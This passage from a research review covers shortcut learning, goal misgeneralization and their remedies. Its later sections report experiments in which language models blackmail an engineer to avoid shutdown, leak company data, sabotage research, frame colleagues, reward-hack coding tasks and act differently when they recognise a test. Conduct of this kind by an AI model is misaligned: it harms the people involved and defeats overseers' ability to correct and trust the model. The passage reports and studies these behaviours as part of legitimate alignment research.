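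They also added a probe's direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at three layers. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, whereas random directions had no such effect. The direction therefore influences behaviour, but a direction that represented benchmark format could do so too. Across models, only one of 15 correlations between measures of evaluation awareness was statistically significant, so a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its score on another.

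### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Research on spurious features has used the same four cells for years. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists 4,795 training images: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A rule based only on the background would be right on 95% of these images and wrong on every image in the two smallest groups.

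This is why the field reports worst-group accuracy, a model's accuracy in the cell where it does worst. In Devbunova's experiment, it would be 0% for the standard probe and 92.8% for the paired one. Unlike the mean, worst-group accuracy also distinguishes a shortcut from guessing, because a coin flip would score about 50% in every cell.

Sagawa and colleagues also trained networks to do well on this measure. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Their method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), looks for the weights θ that minimise the largest average loss in any group g:

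min over θ of max over g of E[ loss(θ; x, y) | group g ].

Group DRO didn't work reliably at first. With ordinary settings, standard training of a ResNet-50 reached 97.3% average and 60.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and group DRO raised the worst-group figure to 76.9%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the spurious feature, both methods scored 41.1% on the worst group. The networks were large enough to fit nearly every training image, and their failures appeared only on new images. Training loss was therefore close to zero in all groups, which left group DRO almost nothing to reduce.

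The remedy was to stop the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. With a much stronger penalty on large weights, group DRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, and with early stopping it reached 86.0%. Under the same restrictions, standard training fell to 21.3% and 6.7%, because a network that can't fit every example lowers its average loss most by fitting the larger groups at the expense of the smallest. These results are old, but group DRO is still a common baseline. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists its worst-group accuracy as 90.6%.

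Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone has to know the shortcut in advance and record where it occurs. It also needs examples in which the shortcut fails. If the training set had no waterbirds on land, that group would have no loss to reduce.

### Training without group labels

For probes, there is a partial remedy that needs no labels. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the usual penalty on a probe's weights. Once every direction in the activations is on the same scale, the penalty works out as

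Σ vₖ² / λₖ,

where vₖ is the weight on direction k and λₖ is the variance of the activations along it. Directions with high variance are cheap to use, which makes them more available in the sense of Hermann and colleagues. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance, and this removes the discount. In simulations with a shortcut that was right 90% of the time and amplified fivefold, it brought worst-group accuracy close to 100% as long as there were fewer noise features than examples. It can't help when the shortcut predicts the label perfectly, since the data then contain no exceptions.

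*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of a shortcut to emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can lead it to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The paper argues that every training example combines the task with a second feature, the persona of a malicious programmer, and that the model learns both. It cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which the same insecure code did not cause the broader misalignment when it was framed as educational.

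The GRASP method has three steps and works with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps the original weight matrices fixed and learns a small update ΔW to add to each.

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way.
2. For each update ΔW, compute the top singular vectors u and v, which give the single strongest component of the change.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the start, removing that component from the gradient g at every step: g ← g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ.

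In theory, a persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, so its effects add up, while a varied task, with many kinds of vulnerability to write, spreads its effects over many directions. Removing the strongest component should remove most of the persona and little of the task. Because the method changes only what the model learns in fine-tuning, the model keeps whatever it already knew along that direction.

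After ordinary fine-tuning, a 32-billion-parameter coding model gave misaligned answers 59.1% of the time, or 4.0% under a scoring rule that leaves out incoherent answers. GRASP reduced both figures to zero, and the model still wrote vulnerable code in 92.3% of held-out coding tasks, compared with 93.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, misaligned answers fell from 2.7% to 0.5% with GRASP. The researchers also fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from right-leaning posts. The model's probability of giving a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose by 0.137 with ordinary training and by 0.061 with GRASP.

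Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets on which their assumptions plausibly hold. If the task were simple and uniform, its own effects could form the strongest component, and GRASP would remove part of the task. They suggest inspecting the component before deciding to remove it, which again requires some idea of what the shortcut is. Measuring success requires this too, because the coding result depends on 800 answers to eight questions that earlier researchers had written to reveal misalignment. Training with GRASP requires no labels, but researchers still need a test on which the task and the persona lead to different answers.

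### Shape, texture and a confounded test

A test that sets two cues against each other can be confounded. In 2019 Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a second. Standard networks classified a cat with elephant skin as "elephant", whereas people usually went by shape. Many researchers concluded that convolutional networks are biased towards texture, and the 2020 paper lists such images among its encouraging examples of out-of-distribution tests.

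Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in the experiment. The texture cue also carried colour and pieces of outline. It filled the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the image than the shape did and was more available. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

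They instead suppressed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy fell. They took 800 photographs from 16 categories and showed altered versions to networks and to 20 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. They suppressed texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but largely keeps edges. They suppressed shape by cutting each picture into squares and shuffling them, using a 3 × 3 grid for global shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. The table gives the share of original accuracy that the networks and the people each kept.

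| | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape. Better training reduced this dependence considerably, so they also conclude that it is not built into the architecture.

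This result is compatible with the 2019 one because the two experiments measure different things. Conflicting images show which cue a network follows when two cues indicate different classes, while suppression shows whether the network needs a particular cue. Suppose a network can recognise an elephant from its skin alone or from its outline alone. It would still recognise the elephant if either cue were removed, but on a picture with an elephant's skin and a cat's outline it has to follow one of them. It could follow texture every time in such pictures and still not need texture to recognise ordinary photographs.

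Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, doubt that the 2019 images measure even preference well. People often disagreed about which texture an image showed. The usual score, the share of correct answers that follow shape, also doesn't show how well a network uses either cue, because 8% correct by shape and 2% by texture gives the same score as 80% and 20%. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on new ones with clearer cues. The new figure depends on the choice of categories, though, since Kim and colleagues picked ten that people recognise by shape and ten by texture.

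In a reply to the suppression experiment, *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a larger loss of accuracy may just mean that the researchers damaged the picture more. The checks that Burgert and colleagues ran on their own methods support this. At nearly the same settings, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the measured texture, while shuffling on the 6 × 6 grid left about 18% of the measured shape.

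Jiang and colleagues therefore measured the damage from blurring and from distorting shapes on one scale. They describe each picture by a fixed set of simple visual features and compute J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage is the fraction of J lost when the pictures are altered, 1 − J(altered)/J(original). At equal damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting the shapes, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape after all.

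But they had also changed how they suppressed each feature, using an ordinary blur for texture and a smooth warping of the image for shape. The blur is less selective than the edge-preserving filter it replaced. At a representative setting, it reduced one of their two measures of shape to 57% of its original value, whereas the warping left both measures of texture above 80%. Some of the accuracy lost to blurring may therefore be due to lost shape. Repeating the comparison at equal damage with the edge-preserving filter would show how much.

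## Testing and training for the intended goal

The systems described so far sort inputs into classes. In reinforcement learning, a system chooses actions, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so the shortcut it learns can be a goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) presented the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one, even though its training feedback was correct.

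### Two definitions

For Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent earns little of the training reward R in a new environment because it still acts capably but appears to pursue a different reward R′. To make "acts capably" precise, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the agent's path through the environment. Either the agent was pursuing some reward, or it was a "device" following a fixed policy d with no aim:

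p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d), summed over possible policies d

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or policy. The definition applies if test reward is low and p_agent exceeds p_device on average. In a small grid world, a policy that kept heading for the goal's old location had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when started elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. The calculation is intractable in large environments, so in their other experiments Langosco and colleagues inferred the goal from behaviour.

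*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond reinforcement learning and adds the condition that the system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the test setting. A system counts as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief fine-tuning, would make it do the task well. For example, an agent that always runs to the end of a level might be tested on levels where the coin is on a ledge too high for it to learn to reach quickly. Langosco and colleagues' definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of capability. They define a "goal" as any task that the system's behaviour can be viewed as performing well, so the system doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire it.

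One of their examples shows why the distinction matters. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know, and during training a partner bot often showed it the right order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of ability. When they replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and was repeatedly penalised, even though its inputs included its past rewards. An agent acting at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this environment, so the competent agent did much worse than an incompetent one.

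Reward hacking differs from goal misgeneralization because the reward is flawed. A system that hacks its reward scores highly on it, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on the reward it was trained with. In principle, measuring the training reward in the new setting can therefore tell them apart, but this requires knowing what the reward would have been. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training contained few harmful questions, so the goal of giving an informative answer was consistent with the feedback. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training. If the raters would have preferred the harmful answer, the feedback was at fault and this is not goal misgeneralization.

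A misgeneralized goal arises in the same way as other shortcuts: a proxy, or stand-in, for the intended goal fits the training data, and the system's inductive bias favours it. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn because they use simpler features or bring rewards more often. In one of their games, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting keys was a good proxy. When keys outnumbered chests in the test, the agents went out of their way to collect keys they didn't need.

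### Moving the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on computer-generated levels with varied layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place, and the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

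An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes. To allow for this, the researchers measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than an invisible one, so the coin may have influenced them slightly. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, their agent earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

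When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents missed it far less often, and more random coins helped further. In the replication, scattering the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. The original levels were already varied, but the coin was always at the end, so adding more of them would not have helped the agents distinguish the coin from the end of the level.

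The agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than simply running right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward during training, gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin did not discernibly change its estimates. The two networks had therefore learned different proxies, and a researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted the agent's behaviour wrongly.

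Another experiment set colour against shape, much like the pictures of cats with elephant skin. An agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way). The agent preferred colour, but this is an error only if the designers meant "lines" rather than "yellow things". Unless they specify which they meant, the test doesn't meet one of Geirhos and colleagues' conditions for a good test, that it has a well-defined intended answer.

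### Letting an adversary choose the levels

In CoinRun, the researchers knew which levels to add. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that can find such levels without anyone identifying the proxy first. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly in it and still do badly on the true goal.

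Standard training maximises average reward over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose total reward in a level runs from 0 to 1 and a share α of the levels are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. Training rarely finds the exact optimum, and if it stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the optimum, it can stop at the one that pursues the proxy whenever α is no larger than ε.

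The alternative uses regret, the gap between what a policy π earns in a level θ and what the best policy would earn there:

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is expected total reward. Training then looks for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret:

min over π of max over θ of G(π; θ).

If the policy can observe the whole level, some policy is optimal in every level, and its worst-case regret is zero. Any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε in every level, including levels that were rare in training. The formula resembles group DRO, but an adversary searches for the bad cases, so nobody has to label them. Because the adversary looks for high regret rather than low reward, it can't just choose levels that no policy can solve.

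Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared the two approaches in three grid worlds. In one, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Agents given standard training went to the corner unless at least about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned to find the cheese when only 1% did. In a second world, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, standard training worked with the cheese elsewhere in just 1% of levels, so the 2% that worked in CoinRun is not a general rule.

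In the third world, a version of the keys and chests game, the most flexible adversary did worse than standard training. It had to estimate regret by comparing the agent's current reward in a level with the highest reward the agent had ever earned there. Where chests are rare, the agent seldom earns a high reward by luck, so the estimate is too low and the adversary overlooks the levels that matter. When the researchers gave the adversary each level's true maximum reward, it prevented misgeneralization in all three worlds, for every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to 1 in 100,000.

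The guarantee assumes that training can include distinguishing levels once the adversary finds them, and that the reward is correct on those levels. If distinguishing levels never occur in training and the adversary can't create them, the method can't work.

### Identical examples, different values

Fine-tuning data for a language model can be consistent with more than one goal. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues, working with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, demonstrated this with chats in which an assistant states its preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. The preferences fit a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses.

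The researchers wrote two versions of a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave. One attributed the cheese preferences to affordability and the other to pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on synthetic documents about the first spec and another on synthetic documents about the second. Then they fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese chats. After fine-tuning, the first model preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

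The models might have learned the values from the documents alone, since the documents discuss them openly. To check, Li and colleagues trained other models on the documents and on general instructions, but not on the cheese chats. These models generalized less well than the ones trained on both the documents and the chats, so the chats did contribute. The earlier training on the documents seems to have acted as part of the inductive bias by making one explanation of the chats easier to learn than the others.

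They also used the method on agentic misalignment, a set of fictional scenarios in which a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking company data. The fine-tuning data consisted of short conversations that contained no such situations. Training on documents about a spec and then on these conversations reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Fine-tuning alone, on conversations that included written reasoning, reduced them to 48% and 14%, respectively. With much more fine-tuning data, both methods brought the rate close to zero in Qwen3-32B, so the test could no longer show whether the documents helped.

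The content of the spec also mattered. After training on a spec that contained only rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its own safety policies to justify harmful acts in 20% of cases. Explaining the values behind the rules reduced this to 2%, and adding more detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

### Training close to the test and far from it

Anthropic found the same problem in its own models. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that this had been enough for models used mainly for chat, but not for models that act on their own with tools. In the agentic misalignment scenarios, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on the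 name.

The obvious remedy was to train on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of "honeypots", situations designed to elicit misbehavior, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on responses that avoided it. In another version, the responses also reasoned about ethics. In a third dataset, less similar to the tests, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The table shows how often the resulting models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

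| Training data | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Honeypots, temptation resisted (30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning (about 30 million) | 3% |
| Honeypots, with ethical reasoning (about 85 million) | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | 19% |
| Advice, complete (3 million) | about 1% |

In the final rewriting, Claude revised each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The table is close to a crossed design whose two factors are the data's distance from the test and the quality of the responses. Quality mattered more on this test, since both kinds of data had little effect with the weaker responses and a large effect with the better ones, although the advice data needed far fewer tokens.

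Kutasov and colleagues also ran a broader automated alignment assessment that resembled none of the training datasets. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour there, and the model trained on advice did best overall. Honeypot training had made the original scenarios nearly in-distribution, so a low score on them gave little evidence of how the model would behave in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on synthetic honeypots, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. That comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

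Training a model on even more distant material, documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well, reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the documents or stories resembled the test.

Bad behaviour can spread as well. In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned reward hacking in coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. The flawed coding reward never reinforced misbehaviour elsewhere, so the spread came from generalization. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. The models learned hacks such as ending a program early with a signal that means success, but the wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. One run of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 65%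 of cases in one test, but its average over all the tests was 12.8%. The two comparable runs of a larger Olmo model averaged about 6%.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a similar spread of good behaviour. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution. They then compared it with a model given the same amount of ordinary training, using 53 alignment, safety and health evaluations outside the training data. The model trained on the conversations scored higher on 44 of them, and its average across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The difference was a statistically significant improvement on 30 evaluations and a significant decline on three.

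In a stricter experiment, the 5% came only from conversations about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, where 1 is best. When the researchers kept the full set of conversations from the first experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead, they found no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations. The gains therefore came from the rewards and not just from the subject matter of the conversations.

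The transfer was more across subjects than across traits. A model rewarded for admitting uncertainty about a medical claim has practised something close to what a test of deception measures. The coding result is harder to explain this way, but a score of 0.400 leaves much room to improve.

### Held-out tests that look like tests

A model that behaves well whenever a situation looks like a test could pass all these evaluations, however far they are from its training data. Anthropic's figures suggest that recognising tests increasingly affects what its models do. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), 43% of the transcripts from automated audits met the company's threshold for evaluation awareness, meaning they showed signs that the model took the situation for a test and that this affected an important choice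 it made. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

These figures come from interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal states, so they can include suspicions that never appear in the model's output. The tools could also make mistakes, like the probes that treated a multiple-choice layout as a sign of evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

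The percentages also don't show whether awareness made the models behave better or worse, and cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of this. Golechha and colleagues tried to measure the effect directly by adding sentences to the prompts of a model that had learned reward hacking. Telling the model it was being tested reduced misbehaviour more than asking it to behave well. In a second model, which had not learned to hack, the same kind of sentence slightly increased misbehaviour. The differences were small, and the researchers are not confident in them.
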